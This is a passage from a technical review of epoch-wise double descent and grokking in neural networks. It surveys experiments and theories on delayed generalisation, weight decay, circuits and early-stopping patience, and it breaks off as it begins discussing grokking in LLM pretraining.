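Splitting the training loss into its parts shows what a network is fitting during each phase. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, did this for three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the training labels wrong. They computed one loss for the correctly labelled images and another for the wrongly labelled ones. The largest network, with six hidden layers, trained for 100,000 epochs and went through three phases:

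| Epochs | Correctly labelled images | Wrongly labelled images | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | The network learns them | It does not yet fit the wrong labels | Falls |
| 100 to 7,000 | It keeps fitting them | It learns the wrong labels | Rises |
| 7,000 to 100,000 | It still fits them | It still fits the wrong labels, and their loss drops slightly further | Falls |

The loss on the wrongly labelled examples kept falling late in training, so the network did not improve in that phase by unlearning the wrong labels. The ordinary training loss, which averages the losses on correctly and wrongly labelled examples, falls in all three phases.

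Fitting all the training labels was not enough to produce a second descent. The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and ended up fitting both kinds of label about as well, but neither showed a second fall in test loss. The middle-sized network's test loss had no clear rise, while the smallest network overfitted and did not recover. This order differs from what Nakkiran and colleagues found for ResNets, where only the smallest networks never got worse.

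Kubo and colleagues also compared the network's activations for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. In the largest network, the two sets of activations became increasingly different from about epoch 1,000, especially in the layers near the output. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activations like those for correctly labelled training images, while misclassified test images produced activations like those for wrongly labelled ones. They suggest that part of the network represents the general pattern and the rest stores the exceptions. The middle-sized network showed a similar separation without a second descent, so separation alone cannot be the cause.

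They argue that differences in learning speed cannot explain good performance in a network that has fitted its wrong labels perfectly. The two-group example answers part of this objection, because its test error still falls even though its fast group keeps all the noise it has absorbed. But that model is too small to fit every wrong label, so it does not show what happens in a network that can.

Other evidence favours the idea that the network learns some useful features slowly. In *Forget Me Not*, Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025) found that, among training examples whose loss was still high during the second descent, most of those the network was then learning had correct labels. The test images it began to classify correctly in this phase were also mostly different from the ones it had started to get wrong while the error rose. If the second descent simply undid the earlier damage, the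 network should have recovered the same images.

Gamba and colleagues measured how sharply the training loss changes when an input image changes slightly. This sharpness rose and fell along with the test error, and peaked higher around wrongly labelled images. Late in training, large networks confidently predicted a wrong label over a wide region around its image, rather than only in the narrow spike that intuition from curve fitting would suggest.

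### When a patience rule should wait

A patience rule reaches the second descent only if its patience lasts longer than the hump in test error. In the two-group example, test error does not fall below its early minimum until about t = 915, more than 800 times the time it took to reach that minimum. In the largest network of Kubo and colleagues, the test loss rose from about epoch 100 to epoch 7,000. A patience of 20 epochs, or even 2,000, would have ended that run during the rise.

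Waiting pays only if the second minimum is lower than the first. For two groups with widely separated speeds, this requires

v²/(b + v) for the fast group < b²/(b + v) for the slow group

The left side is how much the test error rises, and the right side is the most that the slow group can later reduce it. In the example these are 0.17 and 0.95, so it is worth training past the rise. If the slow group had b = 0.1 instead of 1, it could reduce the error by only 0.07. The test error would fall from 1.10 to 0.43, rise to 0.60 and fall to 0.53, so the first minimum would be the better one.

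Up to the peak, the two test curves have the same shape and differ only in height. The training curves are just as similar. An engineer at that point can't tell which case applies without knowing how much of the remaining error is noise and how much is structure still to be learned.

Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that which minimum of test error was lower depended on the share of wrong labels and the network's width. Test error had no hump when fewer than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. The second minimum was lower at 2.5% to 5% for the standard-width network and at 2.5% to 7.5% for a wider one. At 10%, the first minimum was lower for both networks, so an ordinary patience rule would have worked well.

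The noise level alone does not determine whether test error ends below its first minimum. Test error did end below it in some runs by Nakkiran and colleagues with 10% wrong labels, and *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) describes CIFAR-100 with 10% noise as a case where longer training helps. But *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reports that the second descent did not get below the first for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels.

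A second descent may not last, either. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, on 2,048 small photographs of faces, each paired with eight fixed noise patterns. In the largest networks, test loss reached a minimum after about 10,000 updates, rose and then fell again. They warn that any sufficiently expressive diffusion model eventually moves back towards memorising its training images, so they favour large networks with early stopping. Training normally draws new noise patterns at every step, and they cite earlier experiments done that way in which test loss showed no double descent.

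Someone who saves the checkpoint at the first minimum can keep training and risk only computing time. The later model may be useful even if its overall accuracy is no higher, because it gets different examples right. Stern and colleagues averaged the final network's predicted probabilities with those of earlier checkpoints. They used a validation set to choose checkpoints that did well on examples the final network had forgotten. Across several image datasets, with and without label noise, the combination was more accurate than the single checkpoint that early stopping would have kept.

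## Grokking: test accuracy that rises long after training accuracy

The second premise, that the present trend will continue, can also fail when a run seems to have finished. In grokking, a network with perfect training accuracy stays near chance on new examples for thousands of steps before its accuracy on them rises. Someone who treated the flat curves as the final result would discard a network that only needed more training.

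### Two times and a delay

Studies of grokking usually record two points in a run:

memorisation time = first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%

generalisation time = first step at which test accuracy reaches 99%

The delay is the time between training accuracy reaching its threshold and test accuracy reaching its own. Papers differ in the thresholds they choose and in how they define these times. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, use the time after which accuracy stays within a chosen fraction of its best value. A run whose test accuracy levels off at 60% therefore has a generalisation time under their definition, but not under a fixed threshold of 99%.

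In grokking, test accuracy stays poor after the network memorises the training data, for a period much longer than memorisation took. In slow ordinary learning, training and test accuracy both rise late, but close together. Epoch-wise double descent begins with a fall in test error, whereas a network that groks may show no useful test accuracy before the final rise. One run can show both double descent and grokking, depending on which measure you plot. In the best-known example of grokking, validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell, while validation accuracy stayed near chance for almost all of that time. A patience rule based on validation loss would have stopped that run very early.

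### The original experiments

According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at OpenAI came across grokking when they accidentally let a small network train for much longer than usual. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to fill in tables of mathematical operations. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights.

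The best-known run used division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 96 + 2 = 1. The quotient x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network trained on a random half of them, and the other half served as validation data. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so only the equations carried information about size or order.

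Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

The delay depended strongly on how much of the table the network trained on. Power and colleagues varied this share on the task of combining two rearrangements of five objects. At around 25% to 30% of the table, each one-point reduction in the share raised the median generalisation time by 40% to 50%, so a five-point reduction would multiply it by five to eight. Memorisation time stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves stayed closer together.

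Weight decay was the most effective of the training changes that Power and colleagues compared. On the same task, it more than halved the data that the network needed to generalise within 100,000 steps, relative to most of the alternatives. But the network also generalised without weight decay in the million-step run on division, where they left it out to show how late generalisation can begin.

Test accuracy can also stay flat throughout training. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised their training examples but never generalised within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the operation's table.

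### An exact example

Linear regression shows how a model can keep improving after its training curve looks perfect. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, and the right answer is always zero, so all the true weights are zero. The model's weights start at large random values.

The training inputs span only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions, so the model's predictions on them depend only on the part of its weight vector that lies in those 100 dimensions. This is the constrained part, and the part in the other 900 dimensions is the unconstrained part.

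Gradient descent with a small learning rate minimises half the mean squared error plus (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights). To keep the formulas simple, let the training inputs be equally long and at right angles to one another, and choose the unit of time so that the data shrink the constrained part at a rate of 1. Then

constrained part ∝ e^(−(1 + λ)t) ≈ e^(−t)

unconstrained part ∝ e^(−λt)

Only weight decay acts on the unconstrained part. The squared error falls as e^(−2t) for the constrained part and as e^(−2λt) for the unconstrained part. Cutting it a hundredfold therefore takes t = ln(100)/2 ≈ 2.3 for the constrained part and t = ln(100)/(2λ) for the unconstrained part, which is 2,303 when λ = 0.001.

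If new inputs point equally in all directions, a tenth of the initial test error comes from the constrained part and nine tenths from the unconstrained part. On a scale where both errors start at 1,

training error = e^(−2t)

test error = 0.1 × e^(−2t) + 0.9 × e^(−0.002t)

To get an accuracy from this, count a prediction as correct if it is within 0.1 of zero, and let the predictions follow a normal distribution:

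| Time t | Training error | Test error | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.897 | 68% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.882 | 100% | 8% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.737 | 100% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.122 | 100% | 23% |
| 2,303 | 0 | 0.009 | 100% | 71% |
| 3,200 | 0 | 0.0015 | 100% | 99% |

The memorisation time is about 3.2 and the generalisation time about 3,200. Without weight decay, the training error would follow practically the same curve, but the unconstrained part would never shrink and the test error would stay at 0.9. We therefore cannot tell from the training error which run will generalise. A plot that included the weight-decay penalty would show that the weights were still shrinking, but not whether that would help on new data.

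The test error in this example falls smoothly, and only the accuracy has a long plateau, as with the ten-token answers discussed earlier. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, also found that test loss declined without a plateau in their regression experiments, but that a plateau appeared when they counted the share of predictions within a fixed tolerance.

### Proofs for ridge regression

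Linear regression with this kind of weight decay is called ridge regression. Xu and colleagues proved that grokking occurs in it for any noise-free target that is a linear function of fixed features. They define the fitting time as the last step at which the training loss is at least a small value ε, and the generalisation time as the first step at which the test loss is down to some level c. Their theorem requires many more features than examples, enough examples, and weak weight decay. With high probability,

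fitting time ≤ n × ln(A/ε) / (2 × learning rate × μ)

generalisation time ≥ ln(B) / (4 × learning rate × λ)

Here n is the number of examples, and μ measures how strongly the training data act on the direction they constrain least. A grows with the size of the starting weights. B grows with the variance of those weights and the number of surplus features. Since λ appears only in the second bound, a small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long. The theorem also guarantees that the test loss eventually falls below ε.

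In experiments with 100 examples and 1,000 features, generalisation time grew in proportion to 1/λ, consistent with the bound. Both times grew only logarithmically with the size of the starting weights. Two-layer neural networks that had to learn the zero function behaved similarly.

Weight decay pulls the unconstrained weights towards zero whatever their true values are. In the example above, the true values are zero. For other targets, the number of examples the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of the length of the true weight vector, which ensures that a solution with small weights is also accurate. The proof does not cover noisy labels, and Xu and colleagues warn that very weak weight decay might prevent generalisation altogether when labels are noisy.

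### A delay law based on the size of the weights

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a similar formula for neural networks. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. Up to a constant factor,

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V at memorisation / V after generalisation)

where γ is the rate at which V shrinks per step. They put it at the learning rate times λ, or somewhat more for AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay. The derivation assumes that the network first memorises the data with large weights, that a generalising solution with smaller weights exists, and that the network is approximately linear in its weights once it fits the training data.

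They tested the law in 293 runs, mostly one-layer transformers learning addition modulo a prime number. These are the results for addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001:

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Mean generalisation step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 20 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
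| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

In the middle range, stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner. Weight decay that was too strong kept the network from reaching a large-weight solution. The failures with weak weight decay are harder to interpret because those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, while the law implies a delay of roughly 100,000 steps for λ = 0.01.

The law correctly predicts the direction of most effects but only roughly predicts their size. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the predicted delay fell from 1,679 to 1,004 steps, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. The law also predicts that cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the delay ten times longer if the weights at both points stay the same, but the generalisation time grew 57-fold.

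The paper also says that its predictions use the fitted rate γ, about 0.00145, but the predicted delays match a rate of 0.002. Weight decay alone would give the higher rate, since shrinking every weight by a fraction of 0.001 shrinks its square by a fraction of about 0.002. With the fitted rate, the predicted delay for modulus 97 would be about 1,820 steps, compared with a measured 950. The choice of rate affects forecasts in steps but not the correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays. In a separate test on 60 runs with a single group of settings, forecasts made soon after memorisation were off by 34.6% on average, and 57 of the 60 were too long.

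The law did correctly identify sparse parity as a task without grokking. In this task, the label depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is even or odd. The weights were larger at the end of training than at memorisation, and training and test accuracy rose together in all 15 runs.

### Competing circuits

Another line of research examines what the network computes during the plateau. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that a one-layer transformer used after it had grokked modular addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which recounts the experiment, gives the modulus as 113 and describes modular addition as addition on a circle. The network turns the inputs a and b into angles, combines them with trigonometric identities, and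 scores each possible answer c by

cos(w × (a + b − c)), with w a multiple of 2π/113

The score is 1 when c is the right answer. A wrong answer can score almost as high for one value of w, but not for several values at once. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a group of weights that carries out such a computation.

Knowing the method allowed Nanda and colleagues to define two further losses. Restricted loss keeps only the frequencies w that the finished circuit uses, so it measures how well that circuit works alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies, so it shows how well the network does by memorisation. They divided the run into three phases:

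- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall, while test loss and restricted loss stay high.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises and the weights shrink. Training loss and test loss both stay flat.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removes the memorised solution, and test performance jumps.

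For 8,000 epochs, the training and test curves showed no sign of the circuit that was forming. Test accuracy stayed poor because the memorising part of the network still interfered with its answers on new examples. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases in networks that learned other mathematical groups. These losses explain a run after the fact, because researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

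Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* why a general rule replaces the memorising circuit. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas a general rule needs weights of about the same size however many examples it covers. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general rule is more efficient.

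This account led to two new predictions, which experiments confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on a small enough part of its data, so even perfect test accuracy can fall. In semi-grokking, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size improves late and reaches only moderate test accuracy.

The critical size was less well defined than the theory suggests. One semi-grokking run ended at about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while ungrokking runs reached the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

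### From fixed features to feature learning

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to slow change in the network's features, the quantities it computes from the input before combining them into an answer. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the features stay nearly fixed, and the network behaves like a linear model. It can fit the training examples with its initial features even if they suit the task badly. In rich training, the features change, and the network may find some that work on new examples.

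On this account, a delay requires three conditions:

- The initial features match the task poorly.
- There are enough examples for the network to generalise eventually, but not so many that the training loss tracks the test loss throughout.
- The network starts in the lazy regime.

The last condition can be tested directly by using smaller starting weights or a smaller output scale, which should make the features change from the beginning and remove the delay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in several settings.

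Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also emphasise the size of the weights, but describe its effect through the shape of the losses. Plotted against the length of the weight vector, the training loss resembles an L and the test loss a U. A network with large weights can be on the flat part of the L, where training loss is almost zero, but high on one side of the U. Shrinking the weights then lowers the test loss without visibly changing the training loss. Using this picture, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says that the causal link between weight size and the delay remains unclear.

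### A search for a known subspace

Unlike these accounts, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) identifies the network's final representation before training begins, for tasks based on mathematical groups. The main task was again to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so the full table of combinations has 14,400 entries, and the network trained on 40% of them. In 20 runs, every network had memorised its training data by step 390, but the median step at which they generalised was 64,050.

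The network represents each of the 120 rearrangements by a list of numbers called an embedding. The values at any one position in the list, taken across all the rearrangements, form a point in a 120-dimensional space. Jeong and colleagues used the symmetries of the table to calculate a 16-dimensional subspace that preserves all the information needed to combine rearrangements. It is one of two such subspaces that share the smallest possible size. For modular addition, the same calculation gives the sine and cosine of a single frequency, the kind of representation that Nanda and colleagues found by inspecting a trained network.

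When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to this subspace, the median step at which the networks generalised fell from 64,050 to 150. Confining the embeddings to subspaces that lack the necessary information capped test accuracy at a low level, which the researchers could also calculate in advance.

A subtler experiment rotated the starting embeddings partly towards the right subspace without changing their size. The closer the embeddings started to that subspace, the shorter the delay. A curve fitted only to the rotated runs predicted that ordinary runs would generalise at step 63,158, within 1.4% of the actual median. Rotating towards a random subspace of the same dimension did not change the delay.

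In ordinary runs, the embeddings moved towards the right subspace without intervention. The subspace held about 13% of their squared length at the start and a median of 54.5% when the networks generalised. For much of the delay, the networks relied instead on a pattern that records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, which can give at most 1 correct answer in 60. To test whether the embeddings' movement towards the subspace determines the length of the delay, Jeong and colleagues paused ordinary runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings towards it. This cut the delay by a factor of 2.2.

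The plateau depended on batch size. These runs computed each gradient on the whole training set. With small batches, the network memorised and generalised at almost the same time, because memorisation took about three times as many epochs and the search took about a fortieth as many. The method applies only to group tasks, since the right subspace is undefined for data without group structure.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

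| Account | Slow process | What should shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights | Weight decay removes large weights that the training data leave free | Stronger weight decay, within limits |
| Competing circuits | A general rule replaces memorised answers | Stronger weight decay or more data |
| Feature learning | The network replaces its initial features | Smaller starting weights or output scale |
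| Subspace search | The embeddings move towards one particular subspace | Embeddings that start closer to it |

All four accounts describe a fast process that fits the training data and a slower one that leads to generalisation. They are partly compatible, because a general circuit needs suitable features and weight decay can help the network learn them. In the subspace experiments, changes to weight decay accounted for most of a threefold range in the delay. Jeong and colleagues therefore treat the other accounts as explaining the speed of the search and their own as explaining its target.

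The rotation experiment is evidence against any explanation based on weight size alone, because starting embeddings of the same size led to very different delays. It does not refute the delay law, which uses the size of the weights at memorisation, not at the start.

Grokking without weight decay is harder to explain. The model in the ridge-regression example does not generalise without it, and the circuit-efficiency account needs some other pressure towards small weights. Yet the original run on division used no weight decay. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, suggest that weight decay triggers or speeds up a change that otherwise tends to come much later and less sharply. Vedantam and colleagues proved that generalisation can be delayed even in a linear classifier under plain gradient descent.

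Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give an exact case. Each input has one useful feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times a small number s, and d noise features that have nothing to do with the label. The model computes

output = u × v × useful feature + weighted sum of the noise features

It quickly fits most of the n training labels with the noise features, which are much larger. The contribution of the useful feature, k = s × u × v, should reach 1 but grows slowly because s is small. Without weight decay, and with fewer noise features than examples,

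generalisation time ≈ ln[ (1 − k₀)q / (k₀(1 − q)) ] / ( 2 × (1 − d/n) × s )

where k₀ is the starting value of k and q is the value needed for the target test accuracy. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and s = 0.01, a test accuracy of 95% requires q = 0.83. If k starts at 0.01, the generalisation time is about 3,100 units, while the time to reach high training accuracy does not grow as s gets smaller.

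Weight decay hinders generalisation here because a weak feature needs large weights. With λ = 0.001, the useful feature's contribution shrinks to zero and the model never reaches 95%. With λ = 0.0001, the model still reaches 95%, but after a longer delay. The same formulas give a sum of squared weights that rises from about 11 during the plateau to about 166 when the model reaches the target.

Truong and colleagues state a theorem that grokking under weight decay requires larger weights at memorisation than after generalisation. The two results can both hold because the theorem assumes the model can memorise the training set exactly, and 360 noise features cannot fit 400 labels exactly. But an engineer who sees the weights grow during a plateau cannot conclude that the network will never generalise.

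## Whether grokking and double descent occur in ordinary training

Grokking and epoch-wise double descent both break the second premise, that the present trend will continue. An engineer might still decide to ignore them, on the following grounds:

1. Researchers produced the known cases with unusual training recipes.
2. Ordinary recipes lack the ingredients that caused them.
3. Ordinary training curves can therefore be trusted.

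Chou and colleagues supply much of the evidence for the first step of the argument, though they do not take the third. They write that the clean, extreme forms of grokking and double descent rarely arise in real training. Researchers produce them by reducing the training data, weakening weight decay, slowing learning in the hidden layers or adding wrong labels.

Several papers use the word "grokking" loosely. The strict sense requires that test accuracy on the same task still be near chance when training accuracy is nearly perfect.

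### Representation and readout

Chou and colleagues split a classifier at its last layer. Everything before that layer, the encoder, turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation. The last layer, the readout, converts the list into a score for each label:

scores = readout matrix × representation

They then follow the two parts through training with four kinds of measure:

- Linear probe accuracy is the accuracy of a new readout, trained with strong weight decay on the same training examples while the encoder stays frozen. If the new readout beats the network's own, the representation is better than the network's accuracy suggests.
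- Critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower value means better-separated classes.
- Four geometric measures describe the cloud of points that each class forms: its radius, its number of dimensions, and how its centre and its directions of spread line up with those of other classes. They help to explain why the critical dimension changes.
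- Label alignment is high when examples with the same label have more similar representations than examples with different labels. Under simplifying assumptions, a new readout would then start learning quickly.

Critical dimension reflects how much accuracy depends on finding the best readout direction, which the accuracy of the best possible readout does not measure. Suppose two classes form clouds centred at −2 and +2 on one axis, each with a standard deviation of 1 along it. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of points correctly, however wide the clouds are in the other direction. A readout that uses only each point's position along a line at 45 degrees to the axis is still 97.7% accurate if the standard deviation in the other direction is 0.1, but only 65% accurate if it is 5. A readout trained on limited data rarely finds exactly the best direction, so it is less likely to lose accuracy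 when the clouds are narrow.

Chou and colleagues applied these measures to small networks that grokked modular addition, the combination of permutations, and sparse parity. For every task and network type, the critical dimension fell substantially before test accuracy began to rise. Roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, came before that rise. The representation was improving while the test curve was flat, which contradicts a strict reading of the account by Kumar and colleagues, in which features stay fixed until grokking begins. The contradiction is weak where only 5% of the fall on test data came early, because nearly all of the improvement then coincided with or followed the rise in accuracy.

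Chou and colleagues conclude that the better representation did not at first improve test accuracy because the readout was biased towards the training data, having settled on a way of fitting those examples before the representation could support a general answer. Label alignment was higher on training examples than on test examples. The difference was typically largest after training accuracy had saturated and before test accuracy rose, and it then shrank. This evidence is indirect, because label alignment is calculated only from the representations and the labels, and so indicates how a new readout would learn rather than how the network's existing readout behaves.

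Runs without grokking had a much smaller difference in alignment, but their settings also differed. On the permutation task, for example, the fully connected network in the comparison run had 10,800 training examples instead of 6,000, and its last layer started at a hundredth of the scale. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* had already proposed the general idea of two speeds, arguing that both phenomena come from patterns that a network learns at different rates.

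### Two cases that disappear under standard training

The same measures gave a different picture for a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits, which Liu and colleagues had reported in *Omnigrok*. Chou and colleagues reproduced it and then trained a control with more usual settings:

| Setting | Run with delayed generalisation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Factor multiplying the initial weights | 6 | 1 |
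| Training images, out of 60,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Epochs | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Gradient steps, in batches of 200 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

During the plateau of the first run, linear probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe. Chou and colleagues call this case spurious because the delay came from a damaged representation and a badly fitted readout. Neither the delay nor the warning signs appeared in the control.

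The control changed the initial weights, the amount of data and the length of training together, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. It is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that suitable tuning removes the delay in ridge regression. The word "spurious" refers to the cause of the late rise in test accuracy. Accuracy did rise, to about 80%, and the training curve did not predict it.

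As further evidence that the recipe was holding the network back, Chou and colleagues say that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin, easily reaches nearly 98% accuracy on the same task. They give neither a source nor the number of training images, and the figure probably does not come from 1,000 images. *A General Theory for Training Learning Machine* (2017) cites a 1.4% error for a support vector machine in a comparison based on the full training set. In *K-Nearest Neighbour and Support Vector Machine Hybrid Classification* (2020), a support vector machine reached 97.6% accuracy with 6,000 images and hand-designed features.

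A rough correction can use the rule of thumb in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) that ten times as much training data cuts the error by about half. Going from 60,000 images down to 1,000 should then multiply the error by about 3.4, from 1.4% to 4.8%, which is an accuracy of about 95%. The rule may not hold over so wide a range, but the estimate is far enough above 80% that the criticism of the recipe probably stands.

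The evidence on double descent is cleaner because Chou and colleagues changed only the share of wrong labels (0%, 10% or 20%) when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the differences between runs come from the noise. With noise, linear probe accuracy stalled and the critical dimension rose while test accuracy was falling. During the recovery, the representations aligned more closely with the noisy training labels than with the clean ones. This makes the recovery harder to explain, since a network that increasingly fits wrong labels should not get better at predicting the right ones. The earlier explanation, that useful features arrive late, does offer a reason for the improvement.

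### Deeper networks

Most studies of grokking use networks with one or two layers. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on 2,000 to 7,000 images of digits. With 5,000 images, training and test accuracy both rose later in the deeper networks. With 2,000 images, the test accuracy of the 12-layer network began to rise markedly only after training accuracy had reached its maximum, which is close to grokking in the strict sense.

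With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network showed no delay. Test accuracy in the 8-layer and 12-layer networks rose in two surges, the second after training accuracy had peaked. Test accuracy was already well above chance by then, so the second surge was not grokking in the strict sense, but anyone who stopped training at the first plateau would have missed it.

The effect of weight decay depended on the amount of data:

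| Weight decay | 2,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Never generalised | Generalised without delay |
| 0.01 | Delayed rise | Delayed rise |
| 0.05 | Two surges | Two surges |

With 5,000 images, raising weight decay from 0.005 to 0.01 introduced a delay, whereas on modular addition stronger weight decay usually shortened it. Greater depth lengthened the delay. However, these experiments are weak evidence that grokking occurs in ordinary training, because Fan and colleagues produced it by multiplying the initial weights by 8, a method already known to cause it.

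### Robustness that arrives late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) make a much broader claim in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They tested networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In a ResNet-18 with standard initial weights, trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial test images began to rise after about 10,000 steps. After 200,000 steps, it almost matched accuracy on unaltered test images, which had levelled off long before. They found a similar delay in other image networks and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

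Accuracy on ordinary test images rose at the usual time and only accuracy on altered images rose late, so this is not grokking in the strict sense. The result therefore concerns the fourth premise, that the evaluation data resemble the training data. A flat curve on ordinary test images does not show that performance on other kinds of input has stopped changing.

The training setup was also less standard than the initial weights suggest. Humayun and colleagues left out batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread over each batch. ResNets normally include it. When the researchers put it back, the late rise in robustness disappeared or came much later, so the claim that deep networks "always" grok is too strong.

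Transformers are a better test, since they normally use layer normalisation, which works on each example separately. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, kept layer normalisation in image transformers and a small language model and still found late robustness. They used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, to check that the networks had not merely become harder for one method to attack. On CIFAR-10, they allowed changes to the images of only 0.0025, compared with 0.06 to 0.20 in the ResNet-18 experiment by Humayun and colleagues. Unless the two studies scaled their images differently, the stronger test confirms robustness only to far smaller changes.

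Fahradyan and colleagues also tested saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models pretrained on a large and varied text collection, by altering the models' internal representations of the input tokens. Robustness rose relatively early in pretraining instead of long after accuracy had levelled off, and the researchers suggest that the much larger dataset sped it up. The Pythia models had the most ordinary training of the networks in the study and showed the least delay. Their robustness was still low in some cases. In one test, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters kept only 6.6% of its predictions under attack.

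### Forecasting without added noise

The evidence for double descent outside the laboratory is stronger. In *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023) used nine public datasets, including electricity use, exchange rates, road traffic and weather, without adding noise. They took three published transformer models that usually train for at most 10 epochs with an early-stopping patience of 3, and raised the limit to 1,000 epochs and the patience to 1,000, or 200 in some runs. They also held the learning rate constant after epoch 5, whereas the original recipe kept reducing it.

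Several validation loss curves fell, rose and fell again. When Autoformer, a forecasting model, was trained on exchange rates, its validation loss climbed from below 1 to above 2 by around epoch 100, then dropped below its earlier minimum. This loss measures forecasting error directly, so the rise cannot come from growing confidence, as it can in a classifier. Early stopping with a patience of 3 would have ended the run near the start of the rise.

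Longer training did not help reliably. Assandri and colleagues emphasise that their runs set a new record for transformers on 50 of 72 benchmarks, but a record needs only one of the three models to do well. Their table of squared errors, which covers 36 combinations of dataset and forecast length, gives a more modest result for each model:

| Model | Lower test error with longer training |
|---|---|
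| FEDformer | 23 of 36 |
| Autoformer | 19 of 36 |
| Informer | 17 of 36 |

For Autoformer and Informer that is about half. Some curves never turned down again within 1,000 epochs, and others turned down but didn't fall below their first minimum. Autoformer's error in forecasting exchange rates 336 steps ahead more than doubled, from 0.509 to 1.080. If the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, as is usual, the model that did best in the validation period must have done badly in the test period.

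Some of the gains also did not come from double descent. Where the validation loss kept falling, the original runs had stopped too soon or their learning rate had shrunk too quickly. Still, the study shows that validation loss can rise and then fall again on real data without deliberately corrupted labels. Future exchange rates and traffic levels are partly unpredictable, so the training targets are already noisy.

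### A language model in pretraining

Large language models differ most from the original grokking experiments, since most of them are trained on nearly all their text only once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for delayed generalisation in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE. OLMoE is an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks.

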